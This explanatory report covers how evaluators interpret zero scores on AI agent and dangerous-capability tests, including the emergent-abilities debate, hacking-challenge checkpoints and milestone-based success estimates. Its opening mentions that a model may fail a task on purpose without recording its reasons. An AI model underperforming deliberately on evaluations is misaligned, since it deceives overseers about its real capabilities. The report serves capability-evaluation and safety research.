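A transcript records only one set-up, so it can't show whether the model would have succeeded with a better scaffold. A model that fails on purpose may also not write down its reasons. Reviewers disagree too. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its engineers' labels for the type of fault overlapped with those of its AI-assisted review in 74% of cases.

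### Having a person do the task

If a person completes the task in the agent's environment, with the same instructions and tools, the task is possible there. Anthropic recommends checking that experts could pass each task and that two of them would independently agree on whether an attempt passes. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its shorter cybersecurity tasks but has only a few timings for the six longest, so this check is rarest on the tasks that models are most likely to fail.

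A person's success on a task does not prove that the grader accepts every correct answer. The CORE-Bench team completed every task by hand and still missed the grading faults, partly because agents later found valid methods that the team had not anticipated. A task can also break after a person has completed it. One CORE-Bench task became impossible because the dataset it relied on disappeared from the web. A person's success also doesn't show whether the agent had enough tokens to complete the task.

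### Raising the budget until scores flatten

Evaluators can keep raising the token budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues consider the score flat when it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so this check is affordable for a few tasks but expensive for a large suite with many repeats.

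An all-or-nothing score is least informative when it is zero, because it stays there until the first success. A model whose token budget is slightly too small gets the same score as one that would never solve the task. No model finished "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who raised the budget from 5 million to 20 million would have seen no change in the score and might have stopped there. A count of completed steps could have shown that the agent was still making progress.

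Even a real plateau may be due to some other limit. On HealthBench, larger token budgets added only 0.3 points, but letting models revise and resubmit their answers added 14.2 points to the share of answers that passed a set quality level.

### Using a task known to be solvable

Evaluators can also include control tasks they know are possible. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests whether models can find bugs in open-source software. Each of its 77 challenges, drawn from 43 projects, contains at least one confirmed bug, and a model succeeds by producing an input that crashes the program. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, found a bug in 60 challenges, and no model found a bug in 13 of the 77. Those 13 zeros can't be due to a missing bug, and a grader that checks for a crash is unlikely to reject a correct answer because of its wording. The budget or the scaffold could still have caused the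 zeros.

A passing reference solution is weaker evidence that a problem is fair when the grader was built around that solution. Every SWE-bench problem comes with the original programmer's fix, which passes the tests, yet most of the 138 problems OpenAI audited were faulty. The fix for the `get_annotation` problem passed because it contained the name the tests required. This showed that a passing answer existed, but not that the instructions gave an agent enough information to find it.

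A problem can be faulty even if another model has solved it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. A model that programs well could still fail this problem if it didn't remember those notes.

An easier control task, run with the same tools, can reveal a broken environment. If a model fails a control that it has solved elsewhere, the evaluator has good reason to suspect the set-up. A zero on the harder task could still come from the test even if the model passes the control, because the harder task may need more tokens or a tool that the control didn't use.

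## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does all-or-nothing scoring make it look so?

Even a faultless test can hide improvement from one model to the next if its scoring is all-or-nothing. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how much of language models' apparently sudden progress this explains. If scoring is the main cause, a finer score should show models getting closer to success while their all-or-nothing score is still zero. If some abilities really do appear suddenly, a finer score may show no improvement until they appear.

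### The evidence for sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. They plotted published results against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute usually rises with model size. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose well above it.

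In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the best models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, which is equivalent to zero on the arithmetic test.

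Wei and colleagues also describe the largest GPT-3 model's failure to beat guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The model's developers suggested that its design might be the reason and proposed training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

But the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason.

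They also anticipated the main objection to their claim. If a grader accepts only an exact answer, they wrote, small improvements may compound unnoticed and then look like a sudden ability. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

### How a smooth improvement produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a mathematical model. It starts from the loss, which measures a language model's error in predicting the next token. If the language model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11.

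Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, often as a power law. For a model with N parameters,

loss = (N/c)^α

where c and α are constants and α is negative. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies the loss by the same factor, for example by one half. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use the power law as an illustration, and their argument needs only a smooth decline.

Reversing the definition of loss gives the chance that the model produces one token correctly:

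p = exp(−loss)

Now suppose that the answer has T tokens and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of an exact match is

p^T = exp(−T × loss)

This chance stays close to zero while T × loss is large. It reaches 50% when T × loss falls to 0.69, so an answer twice as long needs half the loss to reach the same chance. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for model size, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper, so more of the tested models lie on the flat part near zero.

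The average number of wrong tokens is about T × (1 − p). Once the loss is small, each halving of it roughly halves the number of mistakes. The same models can therefore improve steadily on a count of mistakes while appearing to improve suddenly on exact match.

### A task with 32 steps

The formula also applies to an agent that must complete a series of steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as many as AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", and a failure at any step ends the attempt. Four hypothetical models differ only in how reliably they complete each step.

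| Success per step | Loss per step | Average steps completed | Complete success | Chance of scoring 0 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4.0 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 23.3 | 52% | 0.06% |

The second model is about 43 times as likely as the first to complete the task, but an evaluator who gives each of them ten attempts will probably record zero for both. The fourth model will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who tested only the second and fourth models, which fail 10% and 2% of steps, would probably see the score rise from zero to about 50%.

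Success rates on real tasks can be higher or lower than this formula gives. Failures may cluster in the same attempts. If a model completes every step in nine attempts out of ten and fails every step in the tenth, its success rate is 90% both per step and for the whole task. Agents can also notice a mistake and retry the step.

One very difficult step has the opposite effect. Suppose a model completes 31 of the 32 steps 99% of the time each, and the remaining one 1% of the time. Its average success per step is 96%. If all the steps were equally hard, that average would give complete success 27% of the time, but the actual rate is 0.7%. If the next model completes the difficult step 99% of the time too, the rate of complete success rises to 72%, while the average per step rises from 96% to 99%. This improvement really is sudden, because the model has gained a new skill.

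### Rescoring the evidence

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits and the grader required an exact match, the larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

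They also kept the exact-match score and added more test questions. With enough questions, even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. The extra questions show directly that the smaller models' true success rates were above zero, but too low for the earlier, smaller set of questions to detect. Four model sizes are still too few to settle the exact shape of a curve.

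For a broader test, the researchers used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score, which is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Errors can't compound in a single choice, but the score still has a sharp threshold. If the correct option's probability rises from 30% to 34% while its main rival stays at 32%, the score goes from 0 to 1.

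The 92% figure is weaker evidence than the rescored arithmetic, because a widely used metric will account for many jumps just because it is used so often. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under most of the other metrics. They also warn that a few results will look like sudden jumps by chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models give roughly 88,000 combinations to search.

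"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescored Google's LaMDA models, using outputs that BIG-Bench had published. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly, the jumps disappeared when the paper replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

Finally, they created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump,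 but it may not explain every jump seen in language models.

The paper claims less than some accounts of it suggest. Stanford HAI's article about the work has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The paper argues that some earlier claims of emergent abilities were mirages, and states that language models may still have such abilities.

### Exact results still matter

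The jump in exact results still matters even when a finer metric shows a smooth curve, because a nearly correct sum or a nearly finished attack is often useless. In the 32-step example, going from rare to frequent success changes what someone can do with the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want from a model.

The paper also does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, as Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024). Forecasters can use the compounding formula to predict this only if they already know how reliable the model is at each step, how quickly that reliability is improving, and whether failures are independent.

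### A threshold that remains under finer scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in performance that remained when they changed the metric, as reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same pre-training loss as a larger one trained on less, so loss is a better measure than size alone of how much a model has learned.

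The researchers trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested copies of the three main models, saved throughout training, on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same pre-training loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems, scores stayed at the level expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

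For the two exams, the researchers also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option. This score has no built-in threshold, but it also began to improve only once the loss was near 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not a gain in knowledge.

Their reasoning is easy to check with a four-option question. A model that puts all its probability on one random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither prediction contains any information about the answer, but the second has half the error because it is less confident. The models in the experiment did not get below 0.75 until they passed the threshold. An evaluator looking for early progress on a finer score therefore needs to know what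 a model would score with no information about the answer.

Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat and then climbed gradually, rather than jumping from failure to mastery. Their loss figure of 2.2 cannot serve as a general warning level, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports a limit to the remedy proposed in the 2023 paper. The same three researchers, joined by Hailey Schoelkopf and others, examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute.

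Scores tracked compute less closely when they took account of the wrong options. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the correct answer among everything the model might write rose predictably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers instead calculated the correct answer's share of the probability given to the available options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Converting these shares to Brier scores did not restore the relationship, and converting them to right-or-wrong marks weakened it further.

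Suppose a model gives the correct option a 40% probability. It answers correctly if it gives each of the three wrong options 20%, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 60%. To predict a larger model's score, a forecaster must therefore predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, and errors in these predictions do not cancel out when averaged over many questions. So the 2023 advice to use continuous metrics is incomplete, because a metric can be continuous and still be hard to extrapolate.

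An unchanging average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. At first these changes offset each other and the overall score barely moved, but it began to climb when scores on easy questions started their final rise. Such offsetting can happen on a multiple-choice test, where a model can do worse than guessing, but it cannot explain an average of zero when each task is scored 0 or 1, because every task must then have scored zero.

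### Comparing many models after the same preparation

Some jumps in scores on multiple-choice exams may reflect familiarity with the form of the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) evaluated 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the method of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on a set of mathematics word problems.

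The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. Many older models that had been guessing gained ten points or more, which suggests that the newer ones had scored higher because they had more practice at this kind of task.

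Rewording the questions had a similar effect. Two other benchmarks usually count as the model's answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. With that method, older and newer models trained with equal compute scored about the same. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models did much better than the older ones.

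The improvement with size became less sudden as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models more practice. Abilities appeared in much smaller models, and scores followed compute more closely. Du and colleagues tested their models without such practice, so the threshold they found may partly mark the point at which a model learns to handle the exam's format. A 2024 experiment by Snell and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on a task can make the jump appear in smaller models.

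The finding also matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. If models that scored at the floor improve gradually with size once they are fine-tuned, their earlier scores showed how little practice they had had, and someone with suitable data could provide that practice. But fine-tuning also teaches models something, so the result shows what small models could readily learn as well as what they already knew.

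### Training the same model many times

Developers usually train a large model only once, so they cannot tell how much of the result was due to chance. Training begins with random parameter values and presents the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their seeds and found that some gained an ability that others did not.

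In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models added the longer numbers well and the rest almost always failed. As model size increased, the share of successful models and the average score both rose gradually. But the most common score, which a researcher who trains a single model is most likely to see, jumped at a certain size.

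Suppose the share of training runs that learn a skill rises from 10% to 40%, 70% and 95% across four increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill needs a model of at least the third size. With other random seeds, the first success could have come at a smaller or larger size.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They rescored each answer by its largest loss on any single token. One bad digit is still enough to give an answer a poor score, but the score changes continuously as the model improves, so a tiny improvement can't turn failure into success. The two groups still appeared under this scoring.

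The experiment also revealed a true minimum size. Models with fewer than three layers of processing never learned to add the longer numbers, whatever the random seed, but some three-layer models did. Most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger, so training only one model at each size would have made the minimum look larger than it was.

To study larger models without training them from scratch, the researchers took one with 500 million parameters, replaced part of its final layers with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was questions, most of the models scored close to zero on MMLU because they did not answer in the required form. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the guessing level. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about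 the guessing level or higher. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

Averages do not always rise smoothly, though. In a test of English grammar, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of training sentences that pointed to the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some models had learned the correct rule, while others had learned a simpler, wrong one.

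### What changes inside the model

Abilities can also appear abruptly while a single model is training. In an early example, the ability of OpenAI's first GPT model to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative jumped partway through training, according to Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023).

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied public models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained with ten seeds at each size, and used copies saved during training to find when each model learned a task. One task was to continue a sequence by repeating an earlier part of it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The time of learning varied with the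 seed, but larger models learned earlier on average.

The finer score, the probability of the correct next token, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Those copies were at most 1,000 training steps apart, in a run of 143,000. Saving copies more often might reveal a gradual rise within that interval, but the rise would still take up a very short part of the run.

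The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses when it predicts the next one. To repeat a sequence, the model must find the earlier occurrence of the current token and use the token that followed it. The researchers inserted 16 attention patterns from a copy that could do the task into the copy saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance. The earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed, much like the model that could complete 31 of the 32 steps.

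In a simpler experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained models to apply rules to rows of cells, where each new cell depends only on its neighbours in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the relevant cells, the models learned almost immediately, which shows that a single obstacle, finding those cells, had kept the score flat.

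These jumps are compatible with a smooth pre-training loss. A model learns very many small skills, and each contributes only a little to its average error. If the model learns them at different times, its average error can fall smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo discussed a similar hypothesis in 2023 and accepted that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

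The evidence on seeds and attention comes from small models and simple tasks. Nobody has trained a leading model dozens of times to see how often it gains a dangerous ability. A large model may also learn basic skills so reliably that the seed matters only for the hardest skills.

### Which disagreements are about words

Both sides agree that exact answers to GPT-3's arithmetic problems became common abruptly, while mistakes in individual digits declined steadily. Whether the ability to add was emergent depends on whether "adding" means producing the correct sum or getting closer to it. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) avoids this dispute by treating emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt together. By that definition, addition is emergent when scored by exact match but not when scored by edit distance.

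Researchers also use "emergent" in other senses, which adds to the confusion. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that some call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, whether it appeared suddenly or gradually. Krakauer et al. would reserve the term for cases in which the model has developed a simpler internal mechanism that explains its behaviour, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) explain in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence altogether. An evaluator can decide what a zero means without settling these questions.

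Whether anything measurable improves before the first complete success depends on the task. In GPT-3's arithmetic, the accuracy of individual digits improved before whole answers were correct. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option stayed at the guessing level until the models passed a threshold, but practice made the rise visible in smaller models. In the copying task, the probability of the correct token barely rose before the first success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. All three tasks involve short answers, so applying these results to an agent's attack on a network is an inference.

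Abruptness is also different from unpredictability, which is the greater problem for a safety decision. The rate of complete success on the 32-step task rises abruptly, but anyone who knows the success rate per step can calculate when. A multiple-choice score can rise slowly and still be unpredictable, because it depends on the wrong options as well as the right one.

### What each side implies about a zero

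If errors compound as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe, models of quite different ability can all score zero, and a model with that score may be one modest improvement away from frequent success. Evaluators can find this out in advance by making more attempts to detect rare successes, or by measuring how reliably the model completes each step.

If the ability depends on a missing skill, those measurements can look the same from one model to the next until a model learns the skill. Evaluators would then have little warning, and could infer little from earlier models' zeros about when a model will first score above zero. Chance in training makes the zeros even harder to interpret. If 30% of training runs at a given size would produce a model with the skill, a developer who trains one model of that size has a 70% chance of getting one without it. The developer's next model could then have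 the skill without being any larger.

Under smooth compounding, a lack of progress on a finer score suggests that success is still some way off, but under the missing-skill account it is much less reassuring. Model B from the earlier example always completes eight of ten steps and never the ninth. Its successors could stay at eight steps for several generations, and the first one to learn the ninth might finish the whole task.

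## How do milestones and partial credit measure progress before full success?

To measure how close an agent is to finishing a long task, evaluators can divide the task into milestones, which are intermediate results such as finding a password or logging in to a server. They can count the milestones the agent reaches, or grade its work against a rubric that gives some requirements more weight than others. Both methods give partial credit, a score that rises with the share of the task completed. Evaluators can also start the agent at each milestone in turn, measure how often it completes that milestone, and combine the results to estimate its true success rate on the whole task. All three methods describe the current model and do not establish whether gains on them predict later success.

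### Counting checkpoints

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepRed, a set of ten hacking challenges. In each one, the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, gain full control (root access), and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the root flag in any challenge, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every agent a zero.

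The researchers took their milestones, which they call checkpoints, from walkthroughs that people published after solving the challenges. Typical checkpoints are identifying a service that the target runs, recovering a password and gaining a first foothold. An attempt's score is the share of checkpoints completed, whatever tools the agent used. Ten models each attempted every challenge three times, with up to 60 actions per attempt. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, while the weakest model, Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. The researchers left out expensive models, so 35% is not the best that AI could do at the time.

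Giving partial credit requires judging from a long log whether the agent reached each checkpoint. Human raters needed several hours for their first logs and, with practice, just under an hour each. The researchers therefore had one language model summarise each log and another mark the checkpoints. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.78 between human raters and 0.72 between the humans and the best pair of models. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was negative whichever model did the marking, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the evidence. A low partial score, like a zero, can therefore come from faulty grading.

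A fixed sequence of checkpoints suits DeepRed because each challenge has only one route to the flag, but office tasks can usually be completed in many ways. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, contains 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which the grader checks against the computer's final state, so their order doesn't matter. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned an average partial score of 54.8%. On the longest tasks, completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

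Evaluators can also check progress repeatedly during a run. As *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points out, this shows whether an agent is still advancing, has stalled or has lost ground. In DeepRed, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions. After that they tended to repeat failed commands or start again, so a larger budget alone might not have helped much.

### Checklists and weighted rubrics

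Experts need a lot of time to write checkpoints for every task. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, use a language model for most of that work. People write general rules for a valid checklist item. The model then follows those rules to write a checklist from a task's instructions and official tests, without seeing any agent's attempt. A second model reads the log of a run and marks each item yes or no, or abstains if the log contains too little evidence. The score is the number of yes marks divided by the total number of yes and no marks.

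Three failed runs of one data-analysis task met three, five and nine of the nine requirements on its checklist. For the run that met all nine, the log contained evidence for every item, but the official test rejected the file the agent had saved. If the researchers add the official result to the checklist as a tenth item, that run's score falls from 100% to 90%.

Qin and colleagues used the checklists to study whether "skills", packaged instructions for a type of work, help agents. They compared 1,946 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent had a skill. In 879 pairs both runs failed, so an all-or-nothing score showed no difference. With the skill, the checklist score was more than 10 percentage points higher in 20.9% of those pairs and more than 10 points lower in 18.7%. Agents' results vary between runs, so some of these differences would probably have occurred without the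 skill.

The logs limit what a checklist can detect. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run has the higher checklist score about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. On software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 58 of 74 such pairs received the same score, often because the logs did not show whether the repair worked. Human raters who saw only the logs had similar trouble, giving successful runs an average of 8.9 out of 10 for progress and failed runs 7.9.

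A checklist of this kind counts every item equally. KWBench, a set of 223 professional tasks that Maloo (2026) describes in *KWBench*, uses weights. A judge model applies 15 yes-or-no criteria to each answer: five mandatory, five "good to have" and five "ideal". If the answer meets all the mandatory criteria,

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets. An answer that also meets three good-to-have criteria and one ideal criterion scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.66. An answer that misses even one mandatory criterion scores zero.

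### Multiplying success rates from prepared starting points

When an agent gets stuck, the number of checkpoints it passed doesn't measure its skill at later steps. Evaluators can learn more by starting it past the obstacle. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview never reached the industrial network in AISI's "Cooling Tower", so evaluators could start it there.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this approach in 2024 for dangerous tasks that a model never completes. Their milestone method starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes the next. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product of these rates:

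P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the agent completes milestone 2 after completing milestone 1. The formula assumes that the agent must complete every milestone in the listed order.

Suppose a task has two milestones in sequence, and an agent completes each in 1 of 20 attempts at it. The agent's true success rate on the whole task is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400, or 0.25%. An evaluator who runs 100 attempts at the whole task has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. About 95 of those attempts will fail at the first milestone, so only about five will provide any information about the second.

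With the milestone method, the evaluator makes 100 attempts at the first milestone and 100 at the second. The total work is about the same, since each attempt covers only part of the task. The estimate is zero only if all 100 attempts at either milestone fail, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

The estimate is also more precise. Its variance measures how widely the results would scatter if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times. For 100 attempts at the whole task, the variance is

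(1/400 × 399/400) / 100 ≈ 0.0000249

For each milestone, it is v = (1/20 × 19/20) / 100 = 0.000475. The product of the two estimates then has a variance of

2 × (1/20)² × v + v² ≈ 0.0000026

This is 9.6 times lower, and a simulation with ten million repetitions gave 9.5. An evaluator would need about 960 attempts at the whole task to match that precision. Adding milestones helps less and less, and eight work nearly as well as sixteen.

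The method also ranks the three invented models from the first section correctly, while counting steps does not. Multiplying the rates gives zero for A and B and about 5.6% for C. If B also completes step 10 from a prepared start, the evaluator learns that step 9 is B's only obstacle.

When every attempt fails, milestones give a much lower upper bound on the success rate than whole-task attempts do. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones, and each model failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Forty failures at the whole task would still allow a success rate of up to 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. Using a Bayesian method that treated every success rate as equally likely beforehand, the team calculated an upper limit below one in 2,700. The limit is so low because it is the product of four small rates, which assumes that the agent must succeed at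 all four milestones to complete the task.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what the same record would mean for an agent that can keep trying. Suppose each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p, and the agent can make B attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about B × p⁴. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about (B × p)⁴ / 24.

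Given ten failures at each milestone, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that an agent that always has to start again could make 185 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, while an agent that keeps its progress could make only 10. The smaller number seems more relevant to many cyberattacks, because an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails. Both numbers depend on two assumptions that the test doesn't check: that the agent has no other route to the goal, and that it would do no better at a milestone it had reached by itself than it did from the prepared start.

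### Counting an expert's help in bits

If an agent fails every attempt at a milestone, the product of the observed rates is zero again. Phuong and colleagues then measured how much human help the agent needed, with a method called expert best-of-N. Whenever the agent has to act, the model writes N possible next actions. The evaluators rank them from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If that action is at rank i, the expert's help costs

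log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking the top-ranked action takes 1 bit, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the tenth 6.8.

The formula comes from assuming that the useful action is at rank 1 with probability 1/2, rank 2 with probability 1/6, rank 3 with probability 1/12, and in general rank i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. Reversing the formula gives an implied success rate of 2 to the power of minus the number of bits. If an expert picks ranks 1, 1 and 3 over three steps, the help comes to 5.6 bits and the implied success rate is 1 in 48.

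This conversion is unreliable because the assumed probabilities may be far from the model's real chances. If all N actions would have worked, the agent needed no help, yet the expert's choice still counts as one bit and halves the implied success rate.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that no other formula for converting bits of help into a success rate would solve the problem. Suppose an easy task needs few bits and a hard task needs many. Each trivial step added to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds to the bits needed but barely changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, both tasks need the same number of bits, although the agent still usually succeeds at the easy one and fails at the hard one. A formula that uses only the number of bits must give both tasks the same success rate.

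### How the estimates compared with actual success

Højmark and colleagues also tested both methods in a project for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They chose ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones, in which each step depended on the one before. For each task, a model, usually GPT-4o, made 100 attempts from start to finish and 100 at each milestone. To create the starting point for a later milestone, the researchers copied a randomly chosen run that had completed the previous one.

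They first counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The milestone estimates fitted well, with the actual success rate outside the 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. They then counted any run with the right final answer, which is usually what matters outside a test. The actual rate was outside the interval on seven tasks, and always above it. Here are six of the tasks.

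| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Actual success, milestones in order | Actual success, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program (2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script (2) | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Solve puzzles in a chain of folders (5) | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon (2) | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
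| Analyse food sales (2) | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Double a number repeatedly (8) | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Milestones underestimate success because they cover only the route the evaluator expected. Suppose an agent succeeds by that route in 0.25% of attempts and by other routes in another 2%. Its true success rate is 2.25%, but the milestone estimate is only 0.25%. Extra runs narrow the interval around that estimate, which makes the wrong figure look more certain.

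Agents didn't always follow the expected route. In one task, an agent that had failed an earlier milestone could still guess the next answer from 12 options. In another, the model worked in marathons per hour, while the milestone answer was in kilometres per hour. Agents also sometimes did the work but forgot to submit the intermediate answer. Højmark and colleagues had picked tasks that suited the method, so they expect its errors to be larger on open-ended work such as fixing several bugs in a large program, which an agent can do in any order. The method should work better for setting up a Bitcoin wallet, because the agent needs the software before it can create the wallet, and the wallet before it can generate an address.

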